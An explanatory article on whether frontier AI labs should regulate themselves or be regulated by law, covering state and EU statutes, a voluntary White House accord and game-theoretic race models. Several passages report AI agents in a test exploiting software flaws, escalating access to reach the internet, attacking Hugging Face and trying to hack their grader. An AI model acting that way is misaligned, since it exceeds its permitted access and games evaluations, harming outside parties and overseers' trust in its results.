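# Self-regulation or government regulation of frontier AI labs, and the role of distrust between them

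## The labs, the kinds of rules, and where things stood in December 2026

Frontier AI labs are companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models, or models close to them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best known outside China. Since OpenAI's founding in 2015, people inside and outside these companies have disagreed about whether the companies themselves, governments, or some body in between should limit their work. The dispute intensified in 2026, when several labs asked for rules that would bind all of them, in part because none could be sure how carefully the others were working.

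The word "frontier" is used both loosely and strictly. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) applied it to highly capable general models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety, but they conceded that a regulator would need a more precise definition. Lawmakers have since turned to quantities they can measure. In California, a model counts as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties in the state's law, SB 53, fall on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation).

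A lab's safety decisions affect people who never use its products. Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons: dangerous capabilities can appear without warning and go undetected in testing, developers struggle to stop people misusing a model once it is widely used, and models can spread quickly, beyond the reach of the developer's safeguards. A company that tests too little saves time and money, while strangers would bear much of the harm from a cyberattack or an engineered virus. California's statute defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

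In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described an incident from that year in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A swarm of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program that was grading their work. The incident is named after OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Amodei (2026) argued that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage, and acknowledged that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

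### Four kinds of rule

The least binding kind of rule is a lab's own safety framework, a published policy in which the company names the dangerous capabilities it tests for, sets thresholds, and describes the safeguards it will apply when a model crosses one. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy is an example. The company writes the policy, judges whether it has complied, and can rewrite it. By 2025 such frameworks were common among the major developers, as California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53, though they also found that some developers didn't report enough. A lab can also make individual promises of this kind. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic, alone, to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access who check whether the lab is keeping its safety commitments. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

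In a joint voluntary commitment, several companies publicly make the same promise. President Trump and six AI companies signed one in September 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to have first an internal team and then an external auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the document does not create a common auditor or set a single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves.

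Under supervised self-regulation, an industry body writes rules and enforces them on its members, but a government agency must approve the rules and can change them. American stockbrokers are regulated in this way. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body, makes rules for them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. For frontier AI, the idea is still a proposal. A draft federal bill of June 2026 included part of this idea. It would have required large labs to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and give them access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). But the auditors would have checked each lab against its own safety plan and would have had no part in writing common rules.

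Statute is the most compulsory kind of rule. A legislature sets the duties, and a company that ignores them faces penalties. California's SB 53, for example, requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not make materially false statements about its compliance. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

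Frameworks and statutes overlap more than this ordering suggests. Under SB 53, the developer still chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, but the state requires it to have a framework, publish it and follow it. If a developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. So a large lab's framework is now partly a legal document in California, even though the lab writes it. A stricter statute could set the safety standard itself or let an official stop a release. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked governments to take the power to stop releases.

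### Racing, pacing and self-improving AI

In a collective-action problem, everyone would gain if all held back, but each has reason not to hold back alone. Suppose a lab delays a new model by two months to test it more thoroughly. If its rivals also wait, no lab falls behind and the public gets better-tested models. If they don't wait, the careful lab may lose customers and researchers to them, and the less-tested models reach the public anyway.

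OpenAI described its own position in similar terms on 30 November 2026. In September it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost". The company wrote that it was increasingly making such decisions without knowing whether other labs worked to comparable standards.

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. It is milder than a pause. In Amodei's version, training continues, but companies take enough time to align their models (make them behave as intended) and build safeguards, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. Amodei thought earlier calls for a slowdown, which go back to 2023, had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his view partly because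 of the Hugging Face incident and partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development.

That second development is called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over a growing part of the work of building their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic said this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain because it counts lines and ignores their quality. People still decided which problems to work on, and Anthropic found large gaps between Claude and skilled humans in that kind of judgement.

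Writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" in two ways. In its account, Anthropic uses it only for the end point, an AI system that designs and develops its successor with no human help, and says that no such system exists yet. In his September essay, Amodei applies it to the process already under way. By November he was calling the end point "full" recursive self-improvement.

If each generation of models helps labs build the next one sooner, they have less time to check each generation. The biggest question in the pacing debate, according to an introduction on the economics blog Noahpinion, is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *AI leaders beg* that one of Amodei's suggestions in November was for labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop its successor.

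### The laws on the books

Four laws with duties aimed at developers of the most capable models were on the books in early December 2026:

- California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, as Goodwin (2025) summarised it.
- New York's RAISE Act, whose final version Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, will from 1 January 2027 impose similar duties under a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).
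- Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, a requirement that Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, found in neither of the other two states' laws.
- The European Union's AI Act has since 2 August 2025 obliged providers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data, and obliged providers of the most advanced ones to assess and reduce large-scale risks.

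Only the Californian and European duties were therefore in force that month. The Illinois law takes effect on the same day as New York's, but its audit requirement doesn't start until 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins. The three state laws share definitions, thresholds and a basic structure, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) described this as a sign that a common state model was emerging. California has also passed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set up a framework for independent audits of AI systems and a state registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

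In Europe, the duties took effect a year before the European Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and have a model withdrawn from the market. The EU has postponed another part of the Act, on "high-risk" uses of AI. When that delay was still a proposal, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* made clear that it would not directly affect these powers.

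The United States had no federal safety statute for frontier AI. The June draft came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, who then split it into 11 bills. Its safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Under that bill, developers would publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. No part of the package had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

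Much of the opposition concerned preemption, the rule that a federal law can override state laws on the same subject. The June draft would have blocked states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 1 December Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, and might go ahead without Obernolte. The new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both houses, takes over in January 2027.

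### From 2015 to November 2026

- December 2015: Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others found OpenAI, in part as a counterweight to Google's DeepMind.
- 2023: Anderljung and colleagues, some of them staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, write that self-regulation is unlikely to give enough protection against frontier risks.
- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53.
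- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, the first frontier AI safety law in the United States.
- 27 March 2026: New York completes the RAISE Act.
- July 2026: Illinois enacts SB 315, and the FRONTIER Act enters the House of Representatives.
- 2 August 2026: The European Commission gains its enforcement powers over general-purpose models.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei calls for pacing, and Altman agrees within hours.
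- 29 September 2026: Six AI companies sign the White House Accord.
- 30 November 2026: Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind separately call for legislation, shared limits or an international agreement, all on the same day.

Four positions have formed around these events. Supporters of self-regulation think the labs should set and enforce the limits because they know their own systems best. Supporters of legislation think only law can bind every competitor, including one that would never sign a pledge. Advocates of supervised self-regulation would let an industry body write the rules and give a government agency the final say. Sceptics distrust all the labs' requests for rules, and some, such as the White House adviser David Sacks, call these requests "regulatory capture", an attempt to obtain rules that serve the companies they govern.

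## The case for letting the labs regulate themselves

In 2026 President Trump became the most powerful advocate of self-regulation for AI labs. After AI agents broke into other companies' systems over the summer, he rejected calls for more regulation, arguing that it would hinder the United States in its competition with China, NDTV reported in *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The labs' own leaders rarely go so far, and several of them also want a law but defend self-regulation as the quickest or best-informed way to start.

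### Knowledge and speed

A lab can see its models' faults before anyone else does. The Hugging Face incident began in an internal test at OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The company was running GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model on ExploitGym, which tests whether AI agents can find and exploit real software flaws. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in network software, gained more access rights until they reached a machine with an internet connection, and concluded that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. An official who inspected only the products on sale would have seen none of this. On this argument, the people who ran the test are best placed to write the rule that prevents a repeat.

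But a lab may not act on a danger that its staff know about. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relayed a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The labs' expertise is a good reason to have their staff help write the rules, but a weaker reason to leave the final decision to their executives.

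Companies can also move faster than legislatures. A lab can rewrite its safety policy in weeks. Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July 2026, but the first audits are not due until 2028. The companies that signed the White House Accord in September 2026 agreed to hire external auditors by the end of that year. Unlike the Illinois requirement, however, the Accord's deadline is not legally binding.

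A mistaken law is also hard to undo. If labs learn to build dangerous models with less computing power than California's threshold, SB 53 will not cover those models until legislators change the threshold. Even an order against a single company can take a change of administration to reverse. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, penalised a company called Rytr because its AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented because he thought the agency was stretching its authority by punishing the maker of a general-purpose tool for what other people might do with it. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, the FTC cancelled the order only after Ferguson had become its chair. Still, legislators sometimes correct a law before it does much harm, as the European Union did when it postponed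 the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses.

### Customers, investors and liability

Supporters of self-regulation also point out that carelessness already hurts a company's business. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said at the White House in September that "safety is how trust is earned." Customers who don't trust a model can buy another. The largest labs also have to consider investors, now that they are preparing to sell shares to the public. Sam Altman said that month that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", Basu reported.

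The labs are also subject to the law that applies to every business. At a Reuters event on 25 September, Ferguson argued that it was too early for new AI laws, and that the authorities should first find out whether product liability and consumer protection law are enough. He added that lawmakers shouldn't listen only to the leading companies about how to regulate them. In his view, a company can't blame its AI agent for the agent's actions, any more than the user of a tool can blame the tool. By the end of the month, the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities.

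But existing law has gaps. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that the laws against hacking fit AI agents badly. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies only if a person accessed a computer intentionally. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, nobody at OpenAI had told them to do so.

FTC settlements are also small for companies of this size. Cases against digital businesses have settled for tens of millions of dollars and sometimes $100 million or more, according to Mondaq's *What The Platform Says. What The Platform Does*. OpenAI was reportedly raising money in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and $100 million is less than 0.01% of that. But the maximum fine for violating California's SB 53, which supporters of legislation hold up as a model, is far smaller. The FTC can also make individual officers pay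 and put a company under continuing supervision, which executives may fear more than the settlement.

All these pressures work best on failures that people can see and trace to one company, and they mostly come after the harm. They give a lab less reason to guard against a catastrophe that has never happened.

### The race to the top

Labs compete for researchers as well as customers, and Anthropic has based a theory of self-regulation, the "race to the top", on that competition. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explained it from his experience of hiring. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and a candidate turns down other companies to join Anthropic because of it. Amodei then asks the recruit to tell those companies why. Once a few recruits have done so, he wrote, the other companies become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". Customers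 and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

Other labs can also copy the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the whole industry. Amodei compared the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to organise it, and he thinks people underestimate it for the same reason. He does not mean that a careful lab should hurry to build safe AI before a careless one builds unsafe AI.

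His account explains why labs would copy a practice that recruits admire and that is easy to adopt, such as publishing a safety policy. But if a careful lab delays a new model by three months, it may lose customers to a rival, which then has a good reason not to copy the delay. The process also depends on labs recruiting from the same pool, so it probably has less influence on Chinese labs than on those in San Francisco. The evidence for "almost without fail" is a chief executive's testimony about his own company's influence.

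Amodei described "a real tension" in the race to the top. The strategy works best for the company in the lead, which has more influence over the others, though he wrote that a lab further back still has some. But being ahead also speeds up the field. A lab that builds the best model to gain influence over safety gives its rivals a reason to build faster, which leaves them less time for safety work. Amodei thought Anthropic had handled this tension imperfectly over six years, though he said it had often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. In the same essay he asked for legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself, so even the best-known advocate of the race to the top does not think it is enough for the period he sees ahead.

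### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is the term Trump had that day ordered federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". The signatories declared every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", in wording that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduced. They agreed that each company training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

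1. Internal controls, with which the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also stop models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team with the power to check that these controls work and to see that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who makes a separate assessment of the controls.
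4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which oversees the controls, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The external auditor checks whether a company's controls work as the company intended. None of the four layers sets a risk level at which the company must hold a model back.

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Others attended the meeting but did not sign, including Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir, according to the Hindustan Times.

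Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not name members or explain how it would work. His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start".

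The Accord has no penalties. A former official of CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, criticised its wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, which is not a promise that a company can be shown to have broken. The former official would have written "will" or "shall", and found "will" only in the promise to hold regular meetings. This criticism is slightly too harsh, because the companies also wrote that they "are committed to doing this" whether or not any law requires it. But the official's other criticism, that the Accord doesn't change the companies' commercial incentives, doesn't depend on the wording.

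The FTC might still be able to enforce it. American law forbids businesses to deceive their customers, and a company that publicly promises an outside audit and never arranges one may have done so. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* made this argument about promises that AI companies gave the Biden White House in 2023, and Zweifel-Keegan has applied it to the Accord. Such a case would be harder to make if the promise were vague. It would be much easier, for example, to prove that a company had no auditor than that its controls were not "robust".

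The administration has since made some of the promises more precise. In early October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, with Ferguson among its other leaders. At its first meeting, on 15 October, it set up a working group, led by Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to implement the Accord. It also planned a system for labs to give the government early warning of breaches and hacks. Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules.

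On 3 December officials met the signatories again and set deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) listed from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the internal controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have convened its independent board committee. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, so the timetable gives the Accord its first real test.

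### Industry standards first

John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, would prefer the labs to design ways of coordinating voluntarily before the US government steps in. He said so when he signed a statement by AI company staff in July 2026. The Decoder reported that he valued the statement mainly for making more people aware that coordination was needed. His preference leaves room for a later law. If engineers have already tried out a method of checking one another's work, legislators can adopt something that works instead of inventing one.

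Google DeepMind and Anthropic have argued for a similar role for industry in Europe. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reported on 2 September that the two companies wanted safety standards led by industry and developed alongside government oversight. They argued that industry practices, which change quickly, could address cybersecurity risks and avoid a competitive "race to the bottom". The European Commission had gained its powers to fine developers a month earlier, so industry-led standards in Europe would operate beside a law that already binds the companies, whereas the White House Accord is meant to work without one.

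### The company that does not sign

Voluntary rules do not bind the least careful company, which needs them most. It can refuse to sign, or sign and do little. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) noted that the Accord's controls do not appear to apply to the wider AI industry. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, called big technology companies' attempts at self-regulation "a proven failure" and wanted Congress to act, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

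Supporters of self-regulation can reply that a shared standard affects companies that never agreed to it. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and the usual practice of similar companies is evidence of what was reasonable. If six leading developers hire outside auditors, a seventh will find it harder to justify having none if an accident happens. An insurer could charge that company more or refuse to cover it. Regulators can have a similar effect without a new statute. Zweifel-Keegan argued that Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails already amounts to a federal standard in practice, because companies will need records of who authorised an AI agent's task and with what limits.

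Legislators can also make a voluntary practice mandatory, as California did with safety frameworks. The Accord's signatories allowed for this when they wrote that it "may make sense" to put their steps into law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) found many of the Accord's principles in the federal FRONTIER Act.

The reply is strongest for ordinary accidents, after which victims can sue. It is weaker for a catastrophe, and weaker still for a developer beyond the reach of American courts. A weak standard could even protect careless companies, since a lab that met it could tell a court that it had done what everyone else did. How much the Accord helps will therefore depend on the standards the signatories write at their meetings. The December timetable gave each company a date for its internal standards, but CNA's account of it included no date for common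 ones.

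## Why rivals who all want caution may still race: the collective-action argument

A lab can sincerely want a limit on its work, decline to adopt that limit alone, and ask for a law that imposes it on everyone. These positions are consistent rather than hypocritical if the lab's own restraint would hurt it badly and achieve little. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that each company can slow only itself. A lab that slows down also still has bills to pay. The same paper cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of which run for years.

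Whether labs that all want caution need a law depends on why they race. Two simple games with invented payoffs show the difference between two possible reasons. In each, two equally matched labs choose once, simultaneously, whether to be careful or to race. The payoffs represent everything a lab's leaders care about, including profit and survival.

### The prisoner's dilemma: racing pays whatever the rival does

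In each cell of the table, the lab's own payoff comes first and its rival's second.

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Lab races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival is careful, the lab gets 3 by being careful too and 5 by racing. If the rival races, the lab gets 0 by being careful and 1 by racing. Racing is better for the lab whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both labs race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both being careful.

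Trust doesn't help here. A lab gains 1 point by racing if it is sure its rival will race, and 2 points if it is sure its rival will be careful, so a lab that comes to trust its rival has more reason to race. An inspector's proof that the rival is careful wouldn't stop the lab from racing, and a promise wouldn't either, because each lab does better by breaking it.

A penalty helps if it is large enough. The most a lab can gain by racing is 2, so an expected penalty above 2 makes care the better choice whatever the rival does. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that the regulator catches the lab. A fine of 10 therefore works only if that chance is above 20%. At 5%, the expected penalty is 0.5 and both labs still race. If the expected penalty is between 1 and 2, a lab still gains by racing against a careful rival but not against a racing one, so the law may restrain one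 lab and leave the other to race.

### The assurance game: distrust is enough

Now suppose that each lab would rather be careful, provided the other is careful too.

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab is careful** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Neither lab wants to race against a careful rival, because it would get 4 instead of 5. But a lab that is careful while its rival races gets nothing.

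Let *p* be the probability that the rival will be careful. Care is then worth 5*p* on average, and racing is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*. Care is worth more only if *p* is above two-thirds. Two labs that both prefer caution will therefore race if each thinks the other is only 60% likely to be careful. Each will then see the other racing and conclude that its suspicion was justified.

More rivals make this harder. Suppose a lab has five rivals who decide independently, and a single racer is enough to spoil the result. The probability that all five hold back must be above two-thirds, so the lab must be about 92% confident that each one will. If it is only 90% confident in each, the chance that all five hold back is 59%.

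Distrust alone causes this race. If each lab could reliably verify that the others were being careful, none would want to race, and verification might be enough without penalties. In the prisoner's dilemma, a regulator also needs verification, but only to know which labs to punish.

The White House Accord provides for outside auditors but no penalties. The auditors won't stop the labs racing if the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. They might in an assurance game, but only if each lab learns what the auditors found about how fast and how carefully its rivals are working. The Accord does not require companies to publish the audit results.

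Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, wrote the comparison in general form. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. Call the lab's payoff *a* if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone races and *d* if both race. Care is rational if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

When *a* is larger than *c* and *d* is larger than *b*, as in the assurance game, this means that *p* must be above (*d* − *b*) / [(*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)]. From the inequality they drew five conditions that favour cooperation:

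- High trust: each developer thinks the others likely to cooperate.
- Shared upside: mutual care is worth a lot.
- Low exposure: a developer loses little if it is careful and others aren't.
- Low advantage: a developer gains little by racing while others are careful.
- Shared downside: a race in which everyone joins is bad for everyone.

In the assurance game above, moving any one of the four payoffs by a single point in the helpful direction lowers the trust a lab needs from two-thirds to one-half. Labs that can't build trust in one another can therefore try to change the payoffs. Liability reduces the advantage of racing, for example, and customers who pay more for safer products reduce a careful lab's losses if its rival races. Askell and her co-authors also recommended joint safety research and more outside oversight of development. They thought a company that visibly trusts a rival more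 could give the rival a reason to return the trust, and that a visible loss of trust could spread in the same way.

### How one game turns into the other

The prisoner's dilemma can become an assurance game if the labs share the risk of an accident. In this example, racing by one lab or both exposes both labs to the same accident, which lowers each lab's expected payoff by 3. Mutual care is still worth 3 to each lab, but a lab now gets 2 if it races alone, −3 if it is careful while its rival races, and −2 if both race. Each lab now prefers care if its rival is careful, and it does better by being careful when it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too.

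Such shared losses are plausible. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, described an "AI Three Mile Island", named after the 1979 American nuclear accident, that would damage the whole industry's reputation. But Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, considered this another collective-action problem. Each lab pays in full for its own precautions, while all the labs share the benefit of a good reputation.

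A philosophy teacher's post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates how likely catastrophe must be for the race to stop being a prisoner's dilemma. Two sides can build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. If neither builds it, each gets 0. If one side builds it, that side wins a prize *W*, unless the system is misaligned, in which case both suffer a loss *D*. If both build, each has an even chance of being first. Building alone is worse than not building once the probability of catastrophe exceeds *W* / (*W* + *D*). That threshold is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

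According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more. That would place them at or above the threshold if they think catastrophe is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. One reader objected that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing could value winning far more, which would raise the threshold. The author replied that most government decision-makers don't think this way, though the heads of labs might.

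The post rightly concludes that an agreement above the threshold needs verification and assurance but, strictly speaking, no enforcement. However, the assurance needed is much greater just above the threshold than further above it. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1 and catastrophe −9. The inequality of Askell and her co-authors implies that at an 11% probability of catastrophe, just over the threshold, each side must be about 90% confident that the other will cooperate. At a 20% probability, each need only be 44% confident. The post is also right that the cost of losing doesn't decide which game the two sides are in. But a higher cost raises the trust they need, so a lab that dreads a particular rival's victory will race on less suspicion.

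Some models allow a third possibility, that developers would rather race even if they could all agree to stop. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each player earns 2 points in a round when both play unsafe and 1 point when both play safe. Over a whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe expect 68, multiplied by the chance that accumulated risk does not wipe out their winnings. Racing is therefore better for both until the chance of losing their winnings reaches about 13%. Above that level the players face a real dilemma, because both would do better playing safe but unsafe play remains tempting in every round.

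### More labs, more hostility, more information

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. In the model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, finishes first. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's enmity *e* measures how much it minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

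In a Nash equilibrium, no team gains by changing its own choice alone. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the equilibrium is for each of *n* teams to choose a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or full safety if that figure is above 1. More teams or more enmity (*e*) reduces safety. A larger *μ* increases it, because skill then matters more relative to cutting corners.

Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when *μ* is 2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1:

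| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the model in "Racing to the Precipice", halving the enmity between five teams that know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals' cuts the probability of an AI disaster from 60% to 20%. The paper therefore recommends building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams.

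They found, surprisingly, that information makes the race more dangerous. A leader who knows that the second team is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, while a leader who doesn't know has less reason to. This is a warning about revealing capabilities, but it is little evidence against verifying conduct. Their teams learn how strong a rival is but never whether it is keeping a bargain, and they choose a safety level once, so they can't respond to anything a rival does later. In keeping with this distinction, *Who Can Say No?* proposes that a lab disclose how it governs itself but nothing about what its models can do.

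Later work supports the finding about the number of labs, with some qualifications. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the industry's fixed resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed and the risk rises. Above a critical market size, they race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Consolidation can therefore sometimes improve welfare, as can devices that commit firms to restraint.

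### When rules help and when they hurt

A group led by The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, has studied whether a regulator should punish every developer who takes risks. Their race model first appeared in *To regulate or not* (2019). Two teams compete over many rounds for a large prize. A safe team spends resources on precautions and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe team skips them and moves at a higher speed *s*. If an unsafe team wins, it may suffer a disaster and lose everything. The teams tend to copy whichever strategy has done better, rather than calculating an equilibrium.

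*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) divides short races into three zones according to the risk of disaster. If an unsafe team moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, the paper's formulas give boundaries of about 33% and 78%. Above 78%, teams learn to be safe without any rule. Between 33% and 78%, they would all do better by being safe but drift into being unsafe. Below 33%, they do better collectively by taking the risk.

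Punishing all unsafe development can help in the middle zone, but in the low-risk zone it slows innovation that would benefit every team. A regulator could punish only in the middle zone if it knew the risk and the speed of development, but it rarely knows these early in the life of a technology. Han and his colleagues therefore let teams choose whether to make a mutual commitment to safety. If a team signs and then cheats, its partner or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A team that doesn't sign can take risks without being punished, but the signatories know it hasn't committed and stop taking precautions when they compete with it. In the simulations, this approach improved safety in the middle zone more than punishment alone did, and it avoided over-regulation in the low-risk zone.

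Supporters of self-regulation could cite this result, with two cautions. First, teams in the model choose whether to sign a commitment, but someone enforces it once they do. The White House Accord requires nobody to enforce its commitments. Second, the model's measure of social welfare counts only the teams. A disaster wipes out the risk-taker's winnings but harms nobody outside the race, so a 30% chance of disaster can count as socially desirable. If the model included the public's losses, regulation would reduce welfare in fewer cases, perhaps very few.

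The overview *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that developers need less regulation when they differ widely in how many others they influence. That finding probably matters less for frontier AI, where a few similar companies watch one another closely.

### Can firms pace themselves without a government?

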